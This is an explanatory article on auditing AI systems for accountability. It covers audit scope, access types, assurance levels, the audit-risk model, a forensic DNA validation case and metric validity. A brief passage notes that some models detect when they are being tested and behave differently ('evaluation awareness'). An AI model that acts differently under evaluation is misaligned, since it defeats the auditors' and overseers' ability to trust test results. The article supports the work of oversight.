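# Auditing AI systems for accountability: what quantitative audit tools measure and when their results are valid

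## What an AI audit is and what accountability asks of it

An AI audit is an independent, evidence-based assessment of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, so that somebody can hold that organisation to account. Auditing is older than AI. Financial auditors compare a company's books with accounting rules. For software, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) quotes the standards body IEEE, which defines an audit as an independent evaluation of how far products and processes conform to the regulations, plans and procedures that apply to them. For AI, Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2022) describe an auditor who evaluates an automated decision system against specific criteria and then gives findings and recommendations.

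In everyday usage, people treat auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance as interchangeable, as Bogen (2025) points out in *Assessing AI*. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, call the whole ecosystem "muddled and imprecise". This confusion causes practical problems. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to bring out bad behaviour, and Bogen notes that it can have quite different aims. A team that wants to discover unforeseen harms needs a broad mix of testers who are free to choose their own approach, while a team that wants to know whether one safeguard works may do better with a few specialists and a fixed protocol. An audit is narrower than any of this testing, so a development team that runs a benchmark on its own model has evaluated the model but not audited it.

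In a hypothetical example, a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and an auditor wants to know whether the model treats two groups of applicants fairly. The bank is the auditee, the organisation under audit. Fairness is the construct, an abstract property that nobody can observe directly. The auditor therefore needs an audit metric, a number that she computes by a fixed rule and uses as evidence. She might calculate the share of creditworthy applicants the model rejects in each group, and find that it is 12% in one and 4% in the other.

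Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it under the same conditions. If a second sample of the same month's applications gave 5% and 11%, the auditor could put little trust in her first result of 12% and 4%. Validity is the degree to which evidence and reasoning support the conclusion people draw from a measurement and the use they make of it. Construct validity is the degree to which a metric captures the construct it is named after. This is a problem for the auditor because the bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. For those applicants, "creditworthy" is only an estimate, and it may be based on a credit score with the same bias she is looking for. She could therefore get 12% and 4% every time she repeated the calculation and still be wrong about whether the model is fair.

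### Who does the auditing

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three conventional kinds of audit. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a contractual counterparty does so, for instance a public agency that checks a facial recognition product for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, "ostensibly independent" outsiders are engaged to do so. A problem with this scheme is that some people would call a consultant paid by the auditee a third party, although the payment gives the consultant a reason to please the auditee. It is clearer to distinguish internal auditors, who are employees of the auditee, contracted auditors, who work for it under a contract, and independent auditors, who have neither tie.

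Another odd result of the convention is that journalists, academics and non-profit groups do not, strictly speaking, perform audits. This is hard to accept, since they produced the field's best-known findings. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) counts them as external auditors. It also treats an internal audit team as independent if the team is separate from the product and engineering teams.

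Independence is a matter of degree. According to Bogen, it depends on who controls which systems are examined, who decides on the questions, how much of the findings the public sees, and whether the auditor hopes for a long relationship with the auditee. An audit by an outside organisation can still lack independence in any of these respects. The research organisation METR, which ran model evaluations with leading AI companies, said in 2024 that nobody should consider that work meaningful oversight.

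Insiders have a large advantage in what they can inspect and when. Raji and colleagues say that an outsider can often reach only a model's outputs, whereas an employee can also inspect training data and intermediate versions, and can do so before launch, when the company may still abandon the product. But the company can also control what insiders publish. *Outsider Oversight* reports that Google dismissed researchers on its own AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models.

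A journalist whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed called inside access a possible "trap", because the company decides what the auditor sees, while the outputs are what affect people. Whether an auditor needs inside access seems to depend on the claim being tested. Outputs may be enough to show that a system treats people unequally, but an auditor will usually need inside access to explain why it does, or to find a fault that has not yet appeared in the outputs.

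### Actor and forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, provides the definition of accountability that most AI researchers use. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, a superior or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge the actor, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens traces the word to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required the property holders of his realm to give a count of what they owned, whereas today the authorities are expected to answer to citizens.

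This definition of accountability is deliberately narrow. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates accountability as a mechanism from the use of "accountable" as praise for officials who behave well. People can argue endlessly about whether a company deserves that praise, but they can find out whether a given body is able to summon the company, question it and impose consequences on it.

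Scholars disagree on whether the forum must be able to punish. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, since without it the actor is only volunteering information. He then softens "sanctions" to "consequences", because ombudsmen in many countries have no formal power to punish and still obtain redress for people. On this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability, because publishing records helps a forum but does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine them. Consultation is not enough either, because it gathers views before a decision and obliges nobody to justify anything afterwards.

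Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the scheme to AI and finds an early model for it in Magna Carta, under which four of twenty-five elected barons could bring a complaint to the king and all twenty-five could enforce redress. Kun sometimes says a forum should question and sanction the AI system itself, and sometimes the people responsible for it. The second reading is the workable one because, as Raji and colleagues observe, algorithms are not moral or legal agents. The organisations that design and deploy them must therefore answer for them, so the actor in an audit is the organisation being audited.

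The auditor's 12% and 4% only provide information for the forum. A banking regulator who receives them can ask where the gap comes from and whether the auditor estimated creditworthiness properly. The bank may reply that one group has shorter credit histories. The regulator then decides whether this is a good enough reason and, if it is not, orders a change. People have to do all of this, since computation only produces the figures. A fixed pass mark also depends on human judgement, but that judgement is made earlier, when somebody chooses the mark and decides the consequences of failing.

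Better measurement does not always settle a dispute. Bogen describes the fair-lending monitorship of Upstart, a lending company. The monitor wanted to know whether a model could match the baseline's accuracy with less disparate impact, meaning less uneven effects on different groups. The monitor and Upstart reached an impasse over the proper method, particularly how to account for statistical uncertainty. Both had numbers, but no one had the authority to decide which method to use.

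Governments have long separated auditing from enforcement. Bovens writes that national audit offices expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. Instead, parliament presses the minister, who presses the agency. AI auditors are in the same position as audit offices, but often have no equivalent of parliament to press for changes.

### Early audits, from outside and inside

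Algorithm audits developed from a method for detecting discrimination. In a classic audit study, researchers send two testers who differ only in, say, ethnicity to the same landlord and compare how the landlord treats them, repeating this with many pairs. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing algorithms in a similar way. As Kun recounts, their designs ranged from reading the code to sending real or simulated users to a platform and recording what it returned.

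Two investigations then made the approach famous. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again, and reported that it was biased against defendants of colour. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) uses this case as its opening example. In 2018 the Gender Shades audit found that automated facial analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Ojewale and colleagues count both among the early audits by external journalists, academics and advocates.

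Gender Shades also exposed a gap in official testing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial face recognition but did not measure demographic differences until 2019. According to Raji and colleagues in *Outsider Oversight*, it therefore overlooked for years that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. The institute's accuracy figures may have been sound, but they were averages and did not show these differences between groups.

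Outside audits tend to come after launch, when the system has already hurt people. To address this, Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed a framework in 2020 for audits inside a company before release. It is called SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Each stage produces documents, which together make up the audit report. The framework describes the process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and much of its design comes from older safety work. Aerospace engineers list in advance the ways a component could fail and what would follow, and makers of medical devices must keep a file that records every step of a product's design.

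The framework also distinguishes between a system that works and one that does no harm. A power plant can produce electricity without interruption while polluting a river, and ordinary quality assurance would pass it. The framework could not supply an outside standard, however. In the absence of universal rules, it lets auditors test a product against the company's own AI principles, so the company being audited sets the criteria. Two years later, Raji and other co-authors argued that internal audits tend to serve customers and regulators first, so a developer of policing software will put the interests of the police who use it ahead of those of the neighbourhoods where they use it.

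### What the tools cover

By the early 2020s auditors had many tools to choose from. Ojewale and colleagues studied what these tools were for and whether they helped. They held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms, and built a catalogue of tools. "Tool" here means any software, dataset, procedure or template used in an audit. An earlier version of the study classifies 390 tools, while the later figure, which Kun cites, is 435. The counts by stage below come from the earlier version.

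| Stage of the audit | What the tools help auditors do | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems and harms worth investigating | 43 |
| Standards identification and management | Settle the principles and norms to audit against | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Query a model or its data through the operator's own channels | 12 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence without the operator's help | 42 |
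| Performance analysis | Compute and explain metrics of model behaviour | 116 |
| Audit communication | Present results to a wider audience | 2 |
| Advocacy | Organise action in response to the harms found | 13 |

The numbers add up to 412 because one tool can serve several stages. Ojewale and colleagues group the four stages from standards to performance analysis as "evaluation". These stages account for 354 of the 412 entries, about six times as many as harms discovery, communication and advocacy combined. The study's main finding is that tools are concentrated in evaluation, with far fewer for the stages where an audit has to begin or have an effect.

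Many of the tools in the cluster don't measure anything. The largest group, standards, includes 75 statements of principle and similar documents, and only 8% of the tools in that group come with any code or data. Of the 116 tools for performance analysis, 63 deal with accuracy or safety, 33 with explaining a model's behaviour, 27 with fairness and two with qualitative analysis.

The number of tools is also only a rough guide to need. An auditor can write a clear report with a word processor, so having just two communication tools in the count probably makes that stage look more neglected than it is. The catalogue leans towards English-language, Western tools, and the researchers found most of their interviewees through their professional networks.

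Still, the interviews agree with the counts. Practitioners could not get data. One civil society auditor wanted a way to force companies to hand it over, and complained that the people who do get access are mostly those willing to say nice things. Some practitioners also distrusted the measuring tools. An auditor at a start-up was not convinced that certain popular methods were valid at all, and a government auditor warned that varying a model's inputs at will can produce combinations that no real person has. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a workshop abstract that draws on the same interviews, adds that evaluation tools often work in only one language. New benchmarks in six languages showed that the performance of large language models varied considerably between languages.

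One interviewee thought that designing the penalties that follow an evaluation should matter as much as designing the audit. An earlier survey of 152 practitioners by Costanza-Chock and colleagues supports this view. Over 65% said they lacked a commitment from the auditee to fix the problems within a set time. About 62% used existing tools, and only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit.

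Of the seven stages, Kun matches performance analysis with the forum's debate and judgement, and communication and advocacy with its sanctions. This overstates what the tools do. An advocate can press a regulator to act, but the regulator still has to act. In the process that Ojewale and colleagues draw, judgement and consequences come after advocacy, and the catalogue has no category for either.

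### From a number to a consequence

Several steps connect a bank's loan model to a regulator's order, and an error in any of them undermines the steps that follow. Someone has to decide which system, which version and which harms the audit covers. The auditor turns "fairness" into a metric and estimates it from a limited sample, with some margin of error. She has to check her tools, especially any automated judge, a language model that scores another system's outputs. Then she has to argue that the result will hold in real use, where next year's applicants may differ from this year's. Some AI models can also detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, a problem called evaluation awareness.

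If all of this goes well, the auditor can say that the model behaved acceptably when she measured it. Whether the system is governable is a separate question, which depends on whether responsible people can trace, interpret and contest the model's decisions, and stop and correct the system. Verma and colleagues use the related term auditability for a system's capacity to be independently assessed, which rests on documentation, traceable data and access to logs. Those records help people trace decisions, but they don't give anyone a way to switch the model off. One bank's model could score very well even if no employee could reconstruct why it refused a particular customer, while another bank could have a mediocre model and staff who catch and reverse its mistakes within the day. A regulator therefore needs to know both how the model performs and how well people can govern it before deciding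 on a consequence, and somebody must still have the power and the will to impose that consequence.

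## How an audit's scope is set

Before an auditor computes anything about the bank's loan model, she must decide which claim to check, which unit to examine, which people and dates to cover, what criteria to apply, how much access she needs, how confident she has to be, and when her conclusion will expire.

### The claim

An audit needs a claim that evidence could prove wrong, such as "Between January and June, the loan model's rejection rates for creditworthy applicants in the two groups were within two percentage points of each other." The claim "The loan model is fair" is too vague to test.

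Developers of the most capable AI models often make a claim and invite outsiders to check it. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes how. An assessor may confirm that the developer ran its tests properly and drew sound conclusions from them, or may test the same claim with different methods, and the results can differ. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon, and cites the model's low score on a quiz about pathogens. An assessor who reruns the quiz and gets the same score has confirmed the score but not the claim, because the quiz may only measure general knowledge of microbiology. The Forum also lists cases where outsiders provide a developer with extra staff or expertise. That may be useful, but it isn't an audit, because it doesn't hold the developer to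 any claim.

Buck, a Redwood Research researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong, adds two distinctions. Some assessors generate facts, for instance by attacking a model, while others analyse evidence from someone else, which takes different skills. Assessors can also ask either whether a company handles its current risks adequately or whether it is on track to handle later ones. The second question may matter more, but the answer depends on contentious assumptions about the future, so auditors have to make clear in their report which question they answered.

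### The unit

An auditor can examine a model, the deployed system around it, or the organisation that runs the system. Suppose again that the bank's model wrongly rejects 12% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 4% in the other. In the bank's online service, loan officers review every rejection. They reverse three quarters of the wrongful rejections in the first group and a quarter in the second, so the online service wrongly rejects 3% of creditworthy applicants in each. But half of the creditworthy applicants in each group apply through car dealers, where the model's decision is final. Across the whole bank, the wrongful rejection rates are therefore 7.5% and 3.5%.

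Audits of the model and the bank each find a large gap, while an audit of the online service finds none. All three audits are correct, but it would be a mistake to report, based on the online figures, that auditors had found no gap at the bank.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this an abstraction error: judging the whole from a part that doesn't settle the matter. They describe four ways it happens at companies that develop frontier AI, by which they mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art:

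- The auditor examines the flagship product and misses a riskier internal model or a customised version, much as an audit of the bank's online service misses the car dealers.
- The model stays the same while the company changes a filter, a system prompt or the tools the model can use.
- Each component looks safe, but the assembly is not. A model may refuse harmful requests in a chat and still contribute to harm when other software chains many of its actions together.
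- The public product is secure while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are poorly guarded. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the product's protections.

For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the company as the main unit. This makes sense when the concern is a company's total risk. It is less obvious for the bank, because a rejected applicant may want to know about the one service that rejected her, and a company-wide average could hide a bad product.

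### Population, period and criteria

The auditor then has to decide which cases her result is about. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, warns that an auditor can't find debts that a company left out of its books by sampling the debts it recorded. She has to sample records where the missing debts would appear, such as later payments. Our bank auditor would make the same mistake if she sampled completed applications while an online eligibility check was turning people away before they could apply.

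An audit's scope also includes the period it covers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, under rules set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). Each audit period starts right after the previous one ends, leaving no gap. The auditor's samples must represent the whole period, and she must consider changes to the service during that time, groups such as minors, and personalisation. Two users of a personalised platform can in effect be using different systems, and a sample drawn mostly from one kind of user would miss this. The platform may not interfere with the choice of sample, and the auditor must justify the sample size in her report.

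The criteria are the standard the auditor holds the results against. Under the same regulation, she has to set them before she begins any audit procedure, together with a materiality threshold, the point beyond which errors or deviations would reasonably affect her conclusions. But she has to base the criteria on the benchmarks that the platform itself uses to monitor its compliance. If the platform meets its benchmarks and she only has remarks about them, her conclusion is "positive with comments". A platform with lenient benchmarks therefore seems to have a fair chance of a positive result. The legal requirement shares this weakness with internal audits that test a product against the company's own principles. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own metrics and criteria.

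Criteria can apply to outcomes or to the process that produced them. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) reserve "audit" for checks on outcomes and call a check on both "assurance". They tried their framework on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and on a government agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The framework relies on the assumption that good processes lead to good systems, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge they have not tested. An auditor who checks only the process makes the same assumption, and readers of her report need to know this.

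### What the auditor can see

The claims an auditor can support depend on her access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorted access into types that later proposals have largely kept.

An auditor with black-box access can choose a system's inputs and observe its outputs. Testing this way can show that a failure exists, but finding no failures is weak evidence that there are none, because any set of tests covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The auditor also cannot tell whether the model itself refused a harmful request or a separate filter blocked it, which matters if somebody could remove the filter.

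White-box access lets an auditor see the model's weights and internal computations. She can use gradients, which show how a small change to an input would alter the output, to search for harmful inputs far more efficiently than by guessing. She can study the internal mechanisms behind a bad output. She can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further, to find out whether its refusals hide a harmful ability. If she still finds nothing, she has stronger evidence that the model is safe than black-box access would give, though not proof. Grey-box access covers the many levels in between, such as seeing the probability the model assigned to each possible next word.

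Documentary access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box", covers training data, source code, internal test results and deployment details. It lets an auditor trace a fault to a dataset or a decision and helps her choose better tests. On its own, it shows what the company did and recorded, but it doesn't let her test how the system behaves.

Companies worry that outsiders with white-box access will leak their models. To address this, Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights.

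*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access, arguing that every informative audit needs at least this much because only outputs give concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. Black-box tests also work on any type of model and are easy to repeat. But the paper goes too far in claiming that their results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor tests the same configuration that the public uses, and Brundage and colleagues give many reasons why she might not. Otherwise, the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because black-box access can be necessary for every audit and still be insufficient for many. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier AI still had only black-box access.

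### Four levels of assurance

An audit report should also state how much confidence it offers. Financial auditors already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. For frontier AI companies, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, auditors have more time and access and rely less on the company's word.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
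|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policy | Abilities that take skill to elicit; any deliberate concealment | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access, safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in unsampled systems; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
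| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

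Brundage and colleagues illustrate the differences between the levels with sample conclusions. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that she found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, she might report that she reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. At AAL-3, she could say that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can, as parties to an arms control treaty might assume of each other.

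Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier AI developer and think the leading companies should reach AAL-2 soon. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and their dates for reaching both assume that large investments begin soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are roughly $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

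The scale is helpful mainly because auditors who use it must say what they have taken on trust. But it combines duration, access, breadth and independence into a single number, so two audits at the same level can be quite different. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. Buck classes that review as pure analysis of evidence, whereas the description of AAL-1 gives running tests a large role. Buck also finds it "pretty weird" that *Frontier AI Auditing* conflates the two activities. The access labels are also imprecise. AAL-1 is supposed to need only black-box access, yet it includes the scores behind the model's choice of each word, which Casper and colleagues would call grey-box. It would be safer for a report to give the level and list what the auditor was able to do.

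### The audit-risk model

Financial auditors have a more quantitative way of thinking about confidence. Audit risk is the risk that an auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong, and the PCAOB's *AS 1101* explains what it is made of. Inherent risk is how susceptible the accounts are to a material error before anyone considers the company's controls. Control risk is the risk that those controls fail to prevent or catch the error in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own procedures miss it too. In its simplest form, the model multiplies them:

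audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. She puts inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%. Then

detection risk = 0.05 / (0.80 × 0.50) = 0.125

The auditor expects a material error to occur and get past the company's controls 40% of the time, and her procedures may miss at most one in eight of those errors. Inherent and control risk depend on the company, so she can only assess them. She can change detection risk by testing more or testing better. If the company had no working controls, control risk would be 100%, and she would have to halve her detection risk to 6.25%.

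AS 2315 further splits detection risk into the risk that broad analytical checks miss an error and the risk that detailed tests also miss it. If detection risk can be no higher than 0.125 and the analytical checks would miss half of the remaining errors, the detailed tests can miss at most a quarter of those, since 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125.

The 5% is the chance that the accounts are wrong and the auditor misses it. The chance that accounts she has approved are wrong is higher. If she never raises a false alarm, she approves the 60% of cases where the accounts are sound plus the 5% where she missed an error, so about 7.7% of her approvals (5 out of 65) are mistaken.

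The PCAOB warns that the audit risk model is "not intended to be a mathematical formula" covering every factor, and that its inputs are the auditor's own judgements. For AI, the auditor has much less evidence on which to base those judgements. To estimate inherent risk for the bank, she would need to know how often loan models of this kind treat groups unequally before anyone corrects them, and there is no long record of comparable audits. To estimate control risk, she would need to know what share of such faults the bank's checks catch, which is hard to learn unless somebody plants faults. Detection risk is hard to estimate for the same reason, and the huge number of possible inputs to the AI system makes it harder.

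The detection risk in this multiplication must also be the chance that the auditor misses a fault the company has already missed. If she uses the same benchmark as the bank's own team, she will tend to miss the same faults. In the extreme case she misses every fault the bank missed, so her detection risk is 100% and the audit risk in the example is 40% instead of 5%, even if her tests perform very well on faults in general.

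### How the EU uses the model

Audits under the Digital Services Act take a similar approach, but the rules give no formula or percentage. For every obligation it audits, the auditing organisation must analyse inherent, control and detection risks before it starts its procedures, and update the analysis if new evidence changes its assessment. It then chooses methods that bring the audit risk low enough for "reasonable assurance", which the European Commission defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance.

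The Commission's definitions also make it awkward to multiply the three risks. In financial auditing, all three concern the same error in the accounts. In the EU rules, inherent risk is the risk that the platform breaks an obligation, while control and detection risk concern misstatements in what the platform reports or in the test environment it provides. A platform could break an obligation and report the breach honestly, in which case the product of the three numbers has no clear meaning. The analysis is still useful as a checklist of what can go wrong.

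The risk analysis determines how much the auditor tests. She must always test the platform's internal controls. She must also test compliance directly, including how algorithms behave, where she has reasonable doubts or considers it necessary. For a chatbot or recommender system that uses a large language model, she should first assess whether the platform's controls are appropriate. If they are weak or inconclusive, she should combine several methods, such as analysing logs and running tests in a simulated environment. Starting with the controls saves effort when they are reliable, but it makes the audit depend on her assessment of them, which is hard to get right.

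For each obligation, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the platform's legal obligations negative. An auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance has to explain why in the report. This rule is valuable because an auditor might otherwise be tempted to give a positive conclusion on weak evidence.

### When a conclusion expires

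A Digital Services Act opinion covers a past period, so later changes to the platform's software don't make it false. But people who rely on audits usually want to know about the present, and a conclusion about the present can go out of date quickly. If the bank stops having loan officers review online rejections, the rates in that service go back from 3% in each group to 12% and 4%, even though the model hasn't changed.

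Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the system. It should also define which changes are large enough to require a new review. After such a change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor has reviewed the change. A fixed end date is simpler, but some certificates would stay valid after a major change and others would expire without one.

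How often auditors should reassess each element depends on how fast it changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest a deep assessment of governance and safety culture once or twice a year, separate reviews after new releases and serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of the system's settings and behaviour. It is hard to decide what counts as a material change. Accountants have thresholds for this, but there is no agreement yet on how big a shift in an AI system's capability should cancel a certificate. In December 2025, assessments of frontier AI were still one-off, and companies frequently updated their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risk.

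### A DNA standard that weak audits can meet

Forensic science shows that an audit can be poorly scoped even when a formal standard applies to it. Probabilistic genotyping software helps crime laboratories interpret DNA samples, especially mixtures from several people. It produces a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the DNA fits the hypothesis that a suspect contributed to it with how well it fits the hypothesis that only unknown people did. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say that 91 laboratories in the United States use it. Each laboratory must run its own validation study before using such software in casework, and since 2020 the standard ASB 018 has set requirements for these studies.

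In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) treated the validation studies as audits and asked whether the standard ensures good ones. They analysed the five reports they could find in a public repository, which total more than 280 pages. The reports date from 2016 to 2024 and describe validations of STRmix by laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland. They first extracted every "shall" requirement in the standard and checked each report against the most permissive reading of each requirement. They then coded the standard's goals and the laboratories' practices stage by stage and looked for gaps between them. All five audits could count as compliant but fell short of the standard's goals.

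Much of the trouble began with the choice of what to audit. An analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong number can badly distort the result. The Palm Beach and Maryland audits used the true number, which nobody knows in a real case, so they tested the software without its user. One of the New York audits used analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. Several of the software's failures to link a true contributor to a sample occurred in mixtures of this kind. According to the same report, a trained analyst would notice certain odd results and correct them, but no experiment tested this. ASB 018 allows this omission because it defines the system as software, or software and hardware, and sets separate requirements for accuracy and user input. A laboratory can meet both without measuring how the user's errors affect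 accuracy.

The laboratories also chose their test populations poorly. The test samples were supposed to represent each laboratory's real casework, but the standard doesn't require a laboratory to write down the range of samples it intends to analyse, and none of the five did. They mostly built test sets from convenient samples. Laboratories often analyse mixtures of DNA from relatives, which make false matches more likely because relatives share much of their DNA. Only the Colorado and Maryland audits constructed samples specifically to test for this.

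The audits also lacked pass criteria. ASB 018 refers to "predetermined specifications" but never requires anyone to set them, and the laboratories described good performance with words like "high" and "close". In Maryland's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate reached 16%, yet the laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected". Without a pass mark, no result could count as a failure, and none of the audits used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample.

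The study by Jin and colleagues is better evidence of what ASB 018 permits than of how often laboratories take advantage of it. The researchers expect around a hundred such reports to exist in the United States, but they had five, all from a voluntary repository and all on one program. Only the Maryland report claims to comply with the standard, and three of the others predate it. An accreditation body might also read the requirements more strictly. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software, so they know the practice well but are not neutral observers.

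What the standard permits can still affect whether a court admits the software's results. In at least two federal cases, judges excluded the results because the sample lay outside the range that the laboratory had validated. If an audit sets no such range, the defence cannot argue that a sample falls outside it. In another case, *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court found that the software complied with the relevant standards and counted this in favour of admitting the evidence.

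## How a concept becomes a metric

After settling the scope, the auditor has to turn a word such as "fairness", "safety" or "need" into something countable. American health care provides a well-documented example of failure at this stage. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because places are expensive, the health systems use commercial software to score patients and find those who need the help most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from a large academic hospital.

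The hospital automatically put forward patients whose risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had on average 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year without using race, and health systems treated high cost as a sign of high need. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. They used less care, for reasons that probably include poverty, poor transport and distrust of doctors. A model that predicted cost accurately therefore underestimated their need.

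### From an idea to a number

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms people blame on biased algorithms come from mismatches of this kind, between a construct and the thing somebody measured in its place. Their remedy comes from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things that nobody can observe, such as socioeconomic status. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the same approach to generative AI. They adapt a framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, which separates four levels:

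| Level | What it is | Example: health need |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything that people mean by a term | Pain, disability, danger of death, capacity to benefit from care |
| Systematized concept | An explicit definition, tied to things one can observe | The number of active chronic conditions a patient has |
| Measurement instrument | The procedure that produces the numbers | A rule for counting conditions from the diagnosis codes in hospital records |
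| Measurements | The numbers themselves | 4.8 and 3.8 |

The example in the table is the measure that Obermeyer and colleagues used to check the software. The health systems had gone from "need" to predicted cost without writing down a definition in between. According to Wallach and colleagues, AI developers often skip this step. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping in language models, relied on crowdworkers who had only a loose definition of a stereotype. They had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

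The best practical reason for keeping a definition separate from the instrument seems to be that more people can then notice and dispute what the definition leaves out. Wallach and colleagues imagine measuring how much of a chatbot's output demeans social groups. They define demeaning text by patterns such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. A colleague might notice that the list contains no slurs, and a disabled person might add that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational". Such people can dispute a definition written in plain language, but few of them could find the same gaps in a classifier's code.

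The instrument may also fail to match the definition. Sociolinguists, crowdworkers and members of the groups concerned may each notice different things in the same text, and a bug could drop one pattern from the total. The count of chronic conditions relies on diagnosis codes, which exist only if a doctor has made the diagnosis. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count may miss more of their illnesses, and the true gap could be wider than the measured 4.8 against 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also looking at laboratory results.

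A sound instrument can also give misleading results on the wrong data. Every patient in the hospital study had insurance, so the results are weak evidence about people without it. Lastly, the check on the measurements can fail. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten of the most widely used algorithms of this type, including the one in the study, by how well they predicted cost. That test could not have shown that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

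### Six kinds of validity and how to test them

Researchers divide validity in different ways. Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of construct validity, while *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) treats construct validity as one of five main types of validity. An auditor can run much the same tests under either scheme.

Content validity is the degree to which a metric covers the relevant parts of a concept and leaves out irrelevant ones. To test a metric of health need, for example, an auditor can ask doctors and patients to list what health need consists of and compare their list with what goes into the metric. Cost would have low content validity because it leaves out untreated illness and includes differences in access to care.

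A metric has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same concept. The auditor could ask doctors to rank a sample of patients by need, without seeing the scores, and compare their ranking with the one based on the scores. Agreement is reassuring only if the other measure is sound, since two cost-based products would probably agree. She should also compare the rankings within and between groups. Cost looked like a reasonable stand-in for illness because the two are highly correlated overall, but that correlation hid the difference by race.

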